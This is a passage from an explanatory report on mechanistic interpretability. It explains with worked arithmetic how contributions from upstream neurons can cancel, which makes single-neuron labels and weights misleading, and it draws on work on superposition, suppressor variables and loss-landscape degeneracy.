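# Weight cancellation across upstream neurons and the limits of reading single neurons

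## What does it mean to read a neuron as a concept detector?

Weight cancellation occurs in an artificial neural network when the signals that one neuron receives from several earlier neurons largely offset one another. As a result, a large connection between two neurons may make little difference to what the network does. This matters to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers often find out what makes a single neuron active, label it "dog" or "curve", for example, and then treat the connections between labelled neurons as a wiring diagram. Cancellation can make that diagram wrong even when every label is right. The effect has no settled name, and most papers that mention it discuss it as a by-product of superposition (explained below).

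### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes numbers from earlier neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. If the earlier neurons have activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, then

$$z = w_1a_1 + \dots + w_na_n + b, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons that send signals are upstream, the one that receives them is downstream, and each product $w_ia_i$ is the contribution of one upstream neuron. Suppose two upstream neurons have activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −4, and the downstream neuron has a bias of −1. The total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the downstream neuron fires weakly. If the second activation rises to 2, the total falls to −3 and the neuron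 outputs zero. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors, and whatever meaning a neuron has comes from that process.

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the layers share a channel that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment in the text, and every layer adds its result to it. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons. An MLP layer reads the stream vector $x$, computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$, or uses a smoother function in place of ReLU, and adds $W_{\text{out}}h$ back to the stream. The entries of $h$ are the neuron activations.

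Each neuron reads from the residual stream with a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes to it with a column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The direct connection between two neurons in different MLP layers is called a virtual weight. It is the dot product of the earlier neuron's column with the later neuron's row, and it isn't stored as a parameter. A model has a great many virtual weights, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. MLP layers make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

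### Why single neurons might mean something

The activations of a layer with $n$ neurons are a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the neurons are the coordinate axes. These axes aren't obviously more meaningful than any other set of directions. In the residual stream, they are in principle no more meaningful, because one can rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the network's output.

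ReLU blocks that move inside an MLP layer, because it acts on each coordinate separately. Take two neurons whose totals are (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). Now rotate the pair by 45° first, which gives (1.41, 0). ReLU changes nothing there, and rotating back returns (1, −1), a different answer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the term privileged basis for axes that the architecture singles out in this way. A privileged basis may encourage meaningful properties to line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. (The residual stream turns out to be less symmetrical in practice than on paper. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that its coordinates do have some special significance, and provisionally blamed Adam, a common training algorithm, which rescales each dimension separately.)

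Neuroscientists had a similar hope long before. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1950s, when researchers found cells that fired selectively for dots on a contrasting background or for lines of a particular orientation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean case for artificial networks. A neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if its activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if raising or lowering that activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related things. The second condition is needed because a neuron could track blue perfectly without anything later in the network using it.

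### The *Zoom In* programme and the curve detector

The most influential attempt to explain a whole network in terms of such units began with InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks that they labelled speculative. The claims were that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits (small subgraphs that carry out recognisable computations), and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

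"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" defines a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case where one neuron has all the weight, and in practice the paper mostly studies single neurons. The hope behind its second claim was that anyone who knew what the neurons at both ends of a connection detect could also make sense of the weight between them, and could "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". In one circuit, window detectors excite a car detector at the top of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it at the bottom. The claims are also testable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

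Olah and colleagues' best example of neurons that detect a concept is the curve detectors, a family of ten neurons in an early layer named mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines in a particular orientation. They offered seven kinds of evidence for this, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) developed several of them in detail, often on a single neuron, 3b:379.

1. If one starts from noise and optimises an image to excite the neuron, a curve appears.
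2. Photographs that excite the neuron strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, and the groups separated cleanly by activation.
3. Drawn curves work as well as photographed ones. The best drive the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average, while straight lines and sharp corners have much less effect.
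4. As one rotates a photograph, the neuron gradually stops firing and the neighbour tuned to the next orientation takes over.
5. The incoming weights make sense. Earlier curve detectors of similar orientation excite the neuron, through positive weights that are themselves laid out in the shape of the curve, and those of opposing orientation inhibit it.
6. So do the outgoing ones: the neurons that draw on curve detectors in the next layer respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
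7. A person can set all the weights by hand according to this account and get a working curve detector. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, did so, and their artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about one small family of neurons, and it took months to collect, but it leaves some doubt. Neuron 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and clear curves are rare among the weak activations. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation level by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible, since many of the "unrelated" images turned out on inspection to contain faint curves, but it doesn't rule out a weak second role. The large weights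 have a neat explanation, but *Zoom In* also mentions many smaller ones whose function was not understood, and the sum of many small weights need not be small.

The family of neurons also has gaps, orientations that no single neuron is dedicated to detecting. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which learns feature directions from activations, and found curve features that fill several of these gaps. The network detects those curves with combinations of neurons.

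### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons fail the first test. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and gleaming car fronts as separate things, which suggests that it isn't detecting a shared visual property such as shiny roundness. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated features are called polysemantic. They appear to be the norm in language models, where Elhage, Hume and colleagues describe clean neurons as rare.

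Polysemantic neurons interfere more with reading weights than with reading activations. We can still list the things that excite 4e:55. But a weight is one number, and if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that number represents 25 connections. Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can consider these individually. Perhaps three of the 25 help the network classify images and the other 22 are there because they share the same weight, but we can't tell from the weight alone which three help.

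### Polysemanticity, distributed representation and superposition

People often use these three terms interchangeably. Their differences are easiest to see in a table where each column stands for a feature, each row stands for a neuron, and each entry gives how strongly that feature drives that neuron. If the features have values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ and the columns are $w_1, \dots, w_d$, the layer's activation vector is $h = f_1w_1 + \dots + f_dw_d$.

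**Polysemanticity** means that a neuron's row has large entries for several unrelated features. The term describes an observation and doesn't imply a particular cause.

**Distributed representation** means that one feature's column has large entries for several neurons. For example, *Zoom In* describes a car feature spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

In **superposition**, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the table has more columns than rows. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, so some of the columns must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

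Polysemanticity and distributed representation can occur without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features start on separate neurons and their directions are rotated together by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, so the neurons are polysemantic and each feature is distributed across them. The features are not in superposition, because their directions are still at right angles and reversing the rotation recovers both completely.

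Their other small example shows the opposite case, superposition in which neither feature extends over more than one neuron. A single neuron stores two features in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A later layer can recover the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, and makes an error only when both are present, because $h$ is then zero. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, this recovers about 99% of the variance in each, whereas the best linear readout recovers at most half. Rare features can therefore share a dimension with little error, which is the main reason to expect superposition in trained networks.

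Superposition implies some polysemanticity, because when there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to two of them. But polysemanticity does not imply superposition, and rotated features are not the only counterexample. One natural way for a layer to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$, is to use the identity $4xy = (x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2$ and build each square from a few ReLU neurons. Each neuron then responds to both $x$ and $y$, so an analyst who varied one input at a time would call them all polysemantic, even though only two quantities are involved.

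Sometimes a neuron seems to detect several concepts because the analyst's list leaves out the one concept it encodes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that fire for both the financial and the river sense of "bank". Most of these neurons encoded the word form itself, which is arguably one concept, and only a small remainder showed genuine superposition.

"Distributed" is also ambiguous. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to separate two meanings. In the first, which Olah calls composition, a network might have one neuron for green and another for square, and represent a green square by activating both. The object is distributed over two neurons, but each neuron represents a single feature. In the second, green might be the joint activity of neurons A and B, and square that of D and E, with each of these neurons also serving other colours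 or shapes. An analyst who labels neurons one at a time will miss the green feature in this second code, because it corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron.

There is some direct evidence that directions can be easier to interpret than neurons. Klindt and colleagues scored neurons and directions in an early layer of an image network by how similar each one's five most activating images were. Directions found by a simple clustering method scored higher than the 256 individual neurons. The automated score agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only in early layers, so the result is weak evidence about deeper ones.

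A cautious analyst might set the polysemantic neurons aside and draw the wiring diagram only between neurons that pass tests as strict as those for curves. Suppose one of these neurons is a genuine dog detector with a large positive weight to a downstream neuron. In the curve circuit, using the labels to interpret the weights gave the right answer. But the downstream neuron responds to a sum over all of its inputs, and a photograph of a dog changes many of them at once. The analyst might therefore misinterpret the weight even if the neuron labels are right.

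## How can the contributions of several upstream neurons cancel?

A downstream neuron can have a large positive weight from a perfect dog detector and still not respond to dogs. Suppose one upstream neuron responds only to dogs and has a weight of +1, while another responds equally to dogs and cats and has a weight of −1. A dog raises both activations by the same amount, so the two contributions cancel. The downstream neuron's total input is dog − (dog + cat) = −cat, which means that cats inhibit it and dogs have no effect, even though the label "dog" and the weight of +1 are both correct.

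### Net and gross effects

The same bookkeeping works for any number of neurons. Let $f_1, \dots, f_d$ be the strengths of the features in some input, and let $D_{ij}$ be how strongly feature $j$ drives upstream neuron $i$ (this is the table of neurons and features from the previous section, written as a matrix). The upstream activations are $n = Df$, and the downstream neuron, before its bias and ReLU, computes

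$$z = \sum_i w_i n_i = \sum_i w_i \sum_j D_{ij} f_j = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i w_i D_{ij}\Big) f_j .$$

The last step only changes the order of the sums, from neuron by neuron to feature by feature. The bracket is what one unit of feature $j$ does to the downstream total, which is its net effect. Adding up the same terms without their signs gives the gross effect:

$$\text{net}_j = \sum_i w_i D_{ij}, \qquad \text{gross}_j = \sum_i |w_i D_{ij}| .$$

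Someone who has studied neuron $i$ thoroughly knows $w_i$ and row $i$ of $D$, which is enough to calculate only one term of each sum. The remaining terms belong to other neurons and can add up to anything, so neither the weight nor the label of a single neuron determines the size or even the sign of any feature's net effect.

The net effect is never larger in size than the gross effect. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of gross to net as a measure of cancellation. The ratio is 1 when all the terms have the same sign, and it grows as large positive and negative terms come closer to cancelling. The paper applies it to the routes by which one neuron's signal reaches the output, where a direct connection can cancel an indirect one that passes through a further neuron, but the ratio works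 equally well for features. The gross effect depends on how finely the total is divided into terms, and here each upstream neuron supplies one term. If a term of +1 is split into +3 and −2, the net effect stays the same, but its contribution to the gross effect rises from 1 to 5.

The equation $n = Df$ is also a simplification, because upstream neurons have ReLUs of their own. If the dog neuron fires for faint dogs but the dog-and-cat neuron above doesn't, then faint dogs will excite the downstream neuron and clear ones may not. The algebra is exact only for inputs where each upstream neuron's response is proportional to the features it carries.

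### Cars, dogs and boats

Take three upstream neurons, each of which responds to two things:

$$n_1 = \text{car} + \text{dog}, \qquad n_2 = \text{car} + \text{boat}, \qquad n_3 = \text{dog} + \text{boat}.$$

The downstream neuron has weights (1/2, 1/2, −1/2). The table gives the contribution that one unit of each feature causes through each neuron.

| | car | dog | boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| through neuron 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
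| through neuron 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| through neuron 3 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| net effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gross effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is exactly "car" because the other two features cancel. Dogs contribute +1/2 through neuron 1 and −1/2 through neuron 3, and boats contribute the same amounts through neurons 2 and 3. All three features have the same gross effect, so an analyst who looked only at how much signal each one sends through the connections could not tell them apart.

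An analyst who relied on labels and weights would do no better. Neuron 3 carries no information about cars, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the other two. Dogs and boats don't inhibit the downstream neuron, although an analyst would naturally infer from neuron 3's weight that they do. We also can't determine the net effect of a dog from neuron 1's weight of 1/2. If we keep neuron 1 and its weight fixed and change only the weight of neuron 3, the net effect of a dog is 1 when neuron 3's weight is 1/2, zero when it is −1/2, and −1 when it is −3/2.

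Neuron 3 isn't idle, though. A picture of a car gives the activations (1, 1, 0), and a picture of a dog and a boat gives (1, 1, 2). The first two neurons can't tell these pictures apart. The third can, and its negative weight brings the total down from 1 to 0 when the car is missing. So the weight is an accurate account of what happens when neuron 3 changes and the others stay put. It is a poor account of what happens when a dog appears, because a dog never changes neuron 3 alone. (For the same reason, silencing neuron 3 would make the downstream neuron respond to dogs and boats.)

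This cancellation doesn't require superposition, because there are only three features for three neurons and each feature can be recovered without error. Dog, for instance, is $(n_1 - n_2 + n_3)/2$. But any two features share a neuron, so reading only the neurons that respond to cars doesn't isolate "car". Cars drive neurons 1 and 2 equally, and giving each a weight of 1/2 while ignoring neuron 3 yields car + dog/2 + boat/2. To remove the dog and boat terms, the weight vector has to tilt away from the car column of $D$ until it is at right angles to the dog and boat columns. The only such vector that still gives a car a net effect of 1 is (1/2, 1/2, −1/2), so a network with these upstream neurons can't isolate "car" with simpler weights.

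Contributions can also cancel when features are at right angles to each other. Suppose feature A drives two neurons by (1, 1) and feature B drives them by (1, −1). A downstream neuron with weights (1/2, 1/2) recovers A exactly, and B's contributions of +1/2 and −1/2 cancel. In general, when two vectors are both nonzero in several positions, their dot product can be zero only if positive and negative terms cancel. Cancellation is ruled out only when the weights are zero on every neuron that the unwanted features drive.

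### A fourth feature

Suppose the network also represents trains (the vehicles) and all three neurons carry them, so the train's column of $D$ is (1, 1, 1). The network now has four features in three neurons, so they are in superposition. Under the old weights, a train contributes 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the downstream total is car + train/2. The train's gross effect is 3/2, so two thirds of its signal cancels and the remaining 1/2 is interference.

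No other choice of weights removes this residue without changing the net effect of a car, a dog or a boat. Three neurons can't give four features independent net effects, and here the train's column is half the sum of the other three columns. The train's net effect is therefore half the sum of the other three net effects, whatever the weights. If those are 1, 0 and 0, the train's is 1/2.

Adding a bias of −1/2 and a ReLU nonlinearity helps. The output becomes $\max(0, \text{car} + \text{train}/2 - 1/2)$, so a train alone gives zero and a car alone gives 1/2. When both appear, the output is 1, twice what the car produces alone. So the bias hides the train's effect only when no other input lifts the total above the threshold.

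Another solution is to give neuron 3 a weight of −1. The net effects become 1 for a car, −1/2 for a dog, −1/2 for a boat and 0 for a train. The ReLU then turns the negative total from a lone dog or a lone boat into zero without any bias, and a train has no effect even beside a car. However, a dog now halves the response to a car. The table compares the two designs for features of strength 1.

| In the picture | Weights (1/2, 1/2, −1/2), bias −1/2 | Weights (1/2, 1/2, −1), no bias |
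|---|---|---|
| car | 1/2 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 0 |
| train | 0 | 0 |
| car and train | 1 | 1 |
| car and dog | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both devices appear in trained networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues note that a ReLU makes negative interference harmless as long as only one feature is active, and their small networks learned to make interference negative where possible. Where some positive interference remained, the networks learned a slightly negative bias to cut it off and larger weights to make up for the loss. In the first design above, this means doubling everything, to weights of (1, 1, −1) and a bias of −1, so that a car alone gives 1 again. The gross effect of a dog has then doubled to 2, although its net effect is still zero and dogs are no more relevant than before.

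The bias suppresses faint cars, those with a strength below 1/2, along with the trains. It also fails when several small residues occur together. If neuron 1 also responded to buses, a bus would leave a residue of 1/2, and a bus beside a train would give the same output as a car.

### A weight vector is not an activation pattern

Brain researchers ran into the same arithmetic when they trained linear classifiers on recordings from many electrodes and then read the weights as a map of where in the brain a signal was. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed how this goes wrong with two measurement channels. The first picks up the signal of interest together with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

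$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best weights are (1, −1), since $x_1 - x_2 = s$ exactly. The two weights are equally large, although the second channel is independent of the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a map of such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

The misleading weight can be larger than the informative one, and it needn't be negative. In their second example, the average of channel 1 differs between two experimental conditions (+1.5 in one, −1.5 in the other) and the average of channel 2 doesn't. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. On its own, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and channel 2 a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier raises this to 0.92, and it does so by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical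 Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general rule for this kind of problem. If the noise in the two channels has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best weights are in the ratio

$$w_2 / w_1 = -c\, s_1 / s_2 .$$

The weight on the uninformative channel therefore depends only on the noise. It is zero if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can be arbitrarily large if channel 2 is much quieter than channel 1, because a quiet channel must be amplified a lot to cancel a loud one. In Haufe's example, the correlation is about −0.77 and the ratio of standard deviations is about 2.6, and multiplying their magnitudes gives the factor of two.

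Statisticians call an input like channel 2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives an example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure also changes with age, so a good model has to correct for the patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual. The model therefore gives age a sizeable weight, even though age alone does not help predict the disease.

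Haufe and colleagues distinguish two vectors that are easy to confuse. The weight vector $w$, which they call a filter, describes how to combine the channels to extract the signal. The activation pattern $a$ describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. In the language of this report's example, the pattern for "car" is the car's column of $D$. For a linear model one can calculate the pattern from the filter. Let $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$ be the extracted signal, and suppose that all the variables have an average of zero. We want a vector $a$ such that

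$$x = a\hat{s} + \varepsilon,$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat{s}$. Multiply both sides by $\hat{s}$ and take averages over the data. The remainder drops out and leaves $E[x\hat{s}] = a\,E[\hat{s}^2]$. Since $\hat{s} = x^\top w$, the left side is $E[xx^\top]w$, which is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\Sigma_x$, times $w$. Therefore

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})} .$$

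Each entry of $a$ is the covariance of one channel with the output, divided by the variance of the output. It is the average change in that channel when the output goes up by one.

For the heartbeat example, let $s$ and $d$ be uncorrelated with variances $S$ and $V$. Then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} S+V & V \\ V & V \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} S \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

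The output is $s$, with variance $S$, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second channel drops out, as it should.

The formula does the same for the three neurons. If cars, dogs and boats occur independently and their strengths have equal variance, the neurons' covariance matrix is proportional to a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying that matrix by the weights (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) gives (1, 1, 0), the car's column of $D$, so the negative weight on neuron 3 becomes zero.

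Haufe and colleagues also tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where the signal made up only 10% of the recording and a distractor 60%. The classifier weights' correlation with the true location of the signal was 0.44 without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights, and 0.76 with one that favours small weights. For the patterns calculated from those weights, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. All the weight vectors had large entries in a corner of the grid where there was no signal, and these recurred reliably enough across datasets to pass a significance test. Sparse weights are not necessarily more meaningful, because a sparse filter can extract a signal that is present in many channels, and a filter with many nonzero weights can extract one that is present in only a few.

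The weights are safe to read directly when the channels are uncorrelated. In that case $\Sigma_x$ is diagonal, and each entry of the pattern is the weight times that channel's variance, up to a common factor. Neurons that share features are correlated almost by definition, so this condition fails in the cases that matter here.

The correction has limits too. Suppose that cars and dogs tend to appear together, with correlation $\rho$. The downstream neuron still computes exactly "car", but its pattern becomes $(1+\rho,\ 1,\ \rho)$. Neuron 3's entry is now nonzero because dogs activate it and tend to appear with cars. Haufe and colleagues accept this because the dependence is real, but an analyst who wants to know which neurons carry "car" would still be misled. Neuron 3 also gets a nonzero entry when the downstream neuron extracts "car" imperfectly. With trains included (independent of the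 rest, and equally variable), the pattern is (1.2, 1.2, 0.4), and neuron 3's entry is 0.4 because trains still affect the output.

A pattern also gives different information from a weight, and people disagree about which one matters. Wilming and colleagues tentatively propose that an input can count as important only if it is statistically related to the thing being predicted. By that standard, neuron 3 is unimportant to a car detector, yet it is the only neuron that distinguishes a car from a dog and a boat, and the computation fails without it. The definition seems right for a doctor who wants to learn about a disease from a model. But it is too narrow for someone trying to understand the model's own computation, who needs the pattern to see what the neuron detects and the filter to see how.

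*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extended the argument to deep networks. It notes that when the input contains both a signal and a distractor, the distractor largely determines the direction of the best weight vector. If the distractor changes direction, the weights must change too in order to stay at right angles to it, even if the signal stays the same. The paper then compared the weight vector of every neuron in VGG16, an image classifier, with a direction learned from the data, and found that the learned direction captured more of the information in the neuron's input. We would expect this result if the weights of real neurons are partly there to cancel distractors, but it doesn't measure how much cancels.

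### Cancellation that depends on the data

In the car example, the contributions from dogs cancel because neurons 1 and 3 both respond to dogs and have opposite weights. This works whatever else is in the picture. But contributions can also cancel because of what the pictures contain. Suppose one upstream neuron responds only to dogs, with a weight of +1, and another only to leashes, with a weight of −1. If every dog in the training data is on a leash, and no leash appears without a dog, the two activations always match and their contributions sum to zero.

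The equations for net and gross effect distinguish the two cases. For the car detector, the net effect of a dog is zero. In the dog and leash example, the net effect is +1 for a dog and −1 for a leash, with no cancellation within either feature. The two features cancel each other only when both are present, so a photograph of a stray dog with no leash would give a total of 1.

However, this separation depends on the analyst listing the right features. Someone who had only seen the training data might list "dog on a leash" as a single feature that drives both neurons, and would then calculate a net effect of zero. No amount of further data of the same kind would reveal the error. Finding it requires an input with a dog or a leash but not both, or an account of what makes each upstream neuron fire. Partial cancellation is probably more common than perfect cancellation. In Haufe's second example,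 the noise in the two channels is correlated but not identical, and the classifier's weights reduce the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42.

When cancellation depends on the data, the data no longer determine the weights. The dog and leash neurons could have weights of (5, −5) or (0, 0) in place of (1, −1), and the downstream neuron would behave identically on every training photograph. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this in general. Suppose there are numbers $c_i$, not all zero, for which

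$$\sum_i c_i n_i(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in the data}.$$

Then one can replace the weights $w$ by $w + tc$, for any number $t$, and the downstream total won't change on any of those inputs:

$$(w + tc)\cdot n(x) = w \cdot n(x) + t\,(c \cdot n(x)) = w \cdot n(x).$$

Each downstream neuron can have its own value of $t$, so one such dependence among the upstream neurons leaves one free direction in the weights for each neuron in the next layer.

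Suppose the training pictures for the original three-feature car detector contain no boats. Then $n_1 = \text{car} + \text{dog}$, $n_2 = \text{car}$ and $n_3 = \text{dog}$, so $n_1 - n_2 - n_3 = 0$, and adding any multiple of (1, −1, −1) to the weights doesn't change the output on these pictures. All the weight vectors in this table compute exactly "car" on such data.

| Weights | Gross effect of a dog | Net effect of a boat |
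|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| (10.5, −9.5, −10.5) | 21 | −20 |

The first row describes a downstream neuron that copies neuron 2, with no cancellation. In the last row, all the weights are large and the contributions almost entirely cancel. Neuron 1 has a weight of zero in the first network and 10.5 in the last, but both networks give the same outputs for cars and dogs. Their outputs differ only for boats, by 21.

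Bushnaq and colleagues use this freedom to simplify networks on paper. If some neurons in a layer are combinations of the others on the training data, one can fold their weights into those of the others and disconnect them without changing any activation in the next layer on that data. This turns any other row of the table into the first. The result is easier to read, but disconnecting neurons 1 and 3 this way produces a detector that mistakes boats for cars, an error the network in the third row does not make.

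Training usually narrows the choice. Weight decay, a common method that steadily shrinks all the weights, favours the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Among the weights that compute "car" without boats, that solution is (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), the second row of the table. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay removes the part of the weights along the free direction, so a trained network doesn't respond to variation absent from its training data. But dogs still make cancelling contributions of +1/3 and −1/3, because spreading the weights over three neurons gives a sum of squares of 2/3, compared with 1 for using neuron 2 alone.

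Bushnaq and colleagues say that real activations never have exact dependences, but near-dependences have much the same effect. If $c \cdot n$ typically varies by 0.01 over the data, then adding $10c$ to the weights shifts the downstream total by only about 0.1, though it may change individual weights by 10 or more. The more closely upstream neurons track one another, the less a network's behaviour on familiar inputs constrains the size of the weight from any one of them.

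## Why would training produce weights that cancel?

Training could in principle produce a network without cancellation, in which each neuron responds to one feature and each downstream neuron has weights only from neurons whose features it uses. Several mechanisms push networks away from this design, and their effects would differ if the network had more neurons or started training from different random weights. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each of the competing causes of polysemantic neurons contributes in a trained model. The same is presumably true of the causes of cancellation, which has had less attention.

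### Too few neurons for the features

The best-known explanation is compression. A network has more useful features than neurons, so the features have to share neurons. In the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$, then approximately reconstructs $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on important features. If most features are present most of the time, the network keeps only as many as $h$ has dimensions. If features are rare, it keeps more of them by representing them in overlapping directions.

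That model only stores features. To see whether a network can also compute with features that share neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of every input. Each input is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1, and the network is

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h + b).$$

With enough neurons the task is easy, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. This takes two neurons per feature, and a network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution. Other networks had 100 features but only 40 neurons, with each feature 20% less important than the one before. When features were common, each neuron served a single feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to serve several. At intermediate levels of rarity, many neurons still served a single feature, mostly the most important ones, while others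 became highly polysemantic.

In one network with only a little sharing, Elhage and colleagues traced the weights and found a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. The obvious way for one neuron to serve two features is to give it incoming weights of (1, −1) and outgoing weights of (1, 1), so that it handles the positive side of $x_1$ and the negative side of $x_2$. But then $x_1 = 1$ adds 1 to both outputs, although $|x_2|$ is zero, and $x_2 = -1$ causes the same error in reverse. The pattern in the trained network uses unequal weights, and the example they give is (2, −1/2) for the incoming weights and (1/2, 2) for the outgoing ones:

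$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2), \qquad \text{output 1 receives } \tfrac12 h, \qquad \text{output 2 receives } 2h.$$

| Input | Activation $h$ | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| $x_2 = -1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

Compared with equal weights, these reduce the error in output 1 from 1 to 1/4 but raise the error in output 2 from 1 to 4. Another neuron can remove the larger error by strongly inhibiting output 2 in just those cases where the shared neuron would wrongly excite it. If this inhibitory neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, a weight of −4 to output 2 cancels the interference exactly, and a more negative weight makes the total negative, so the output's ReLU sets it to zero. Like the simpler networks described earlier, this one turns positive interference into negative interference.

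Training produced cancellation in this case. The gross effect of $x_1$ on output 2 is at least 8, but its net effect is zero or less. Reading the shared neuron on its own would badly mislead an analyst. It fires four times as strongly for $x_1$ as for $x_2$, so the analyst would probably label it a detector of $x_1$, but its weight to output 2 is four times its weight to output 1.

The repair fails when both features are present. If $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the shared neuron adds 3 to output 2 and the inhibitory neuron subtracts 4. The remaining −1 cancels the 1 from $x_2$'s own positive-side neuron, so the output is 0 when it should be 1. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently, this happens about once in 10,000 inputs. The compression explanation therefore predicts more cancellation when features are rare and neurons are scarce, and less as the network gets wider. The direct evidence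 for it is only two instances of the pattern in one small network, which also had a few weights that the pattern didn't explain.

Compression also doesn't have to lead to much cancellation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rare features. Under squared error, the network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the others. Under the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The outgoing weights were almost proportional (cosine similarity 0.996) to the pseudoinverse of the incoming weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the mixing. In the car example, that matrix is an exact inverse, and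 the cancelling weights (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) are one of its rows. But here the features' sets of neurons overlapped so little that each output used essentially the same neurons that encoded its feature. The network limited the remaining interference partly by shrinking every output to about 81% of the right value.

### Averaging over many neurons

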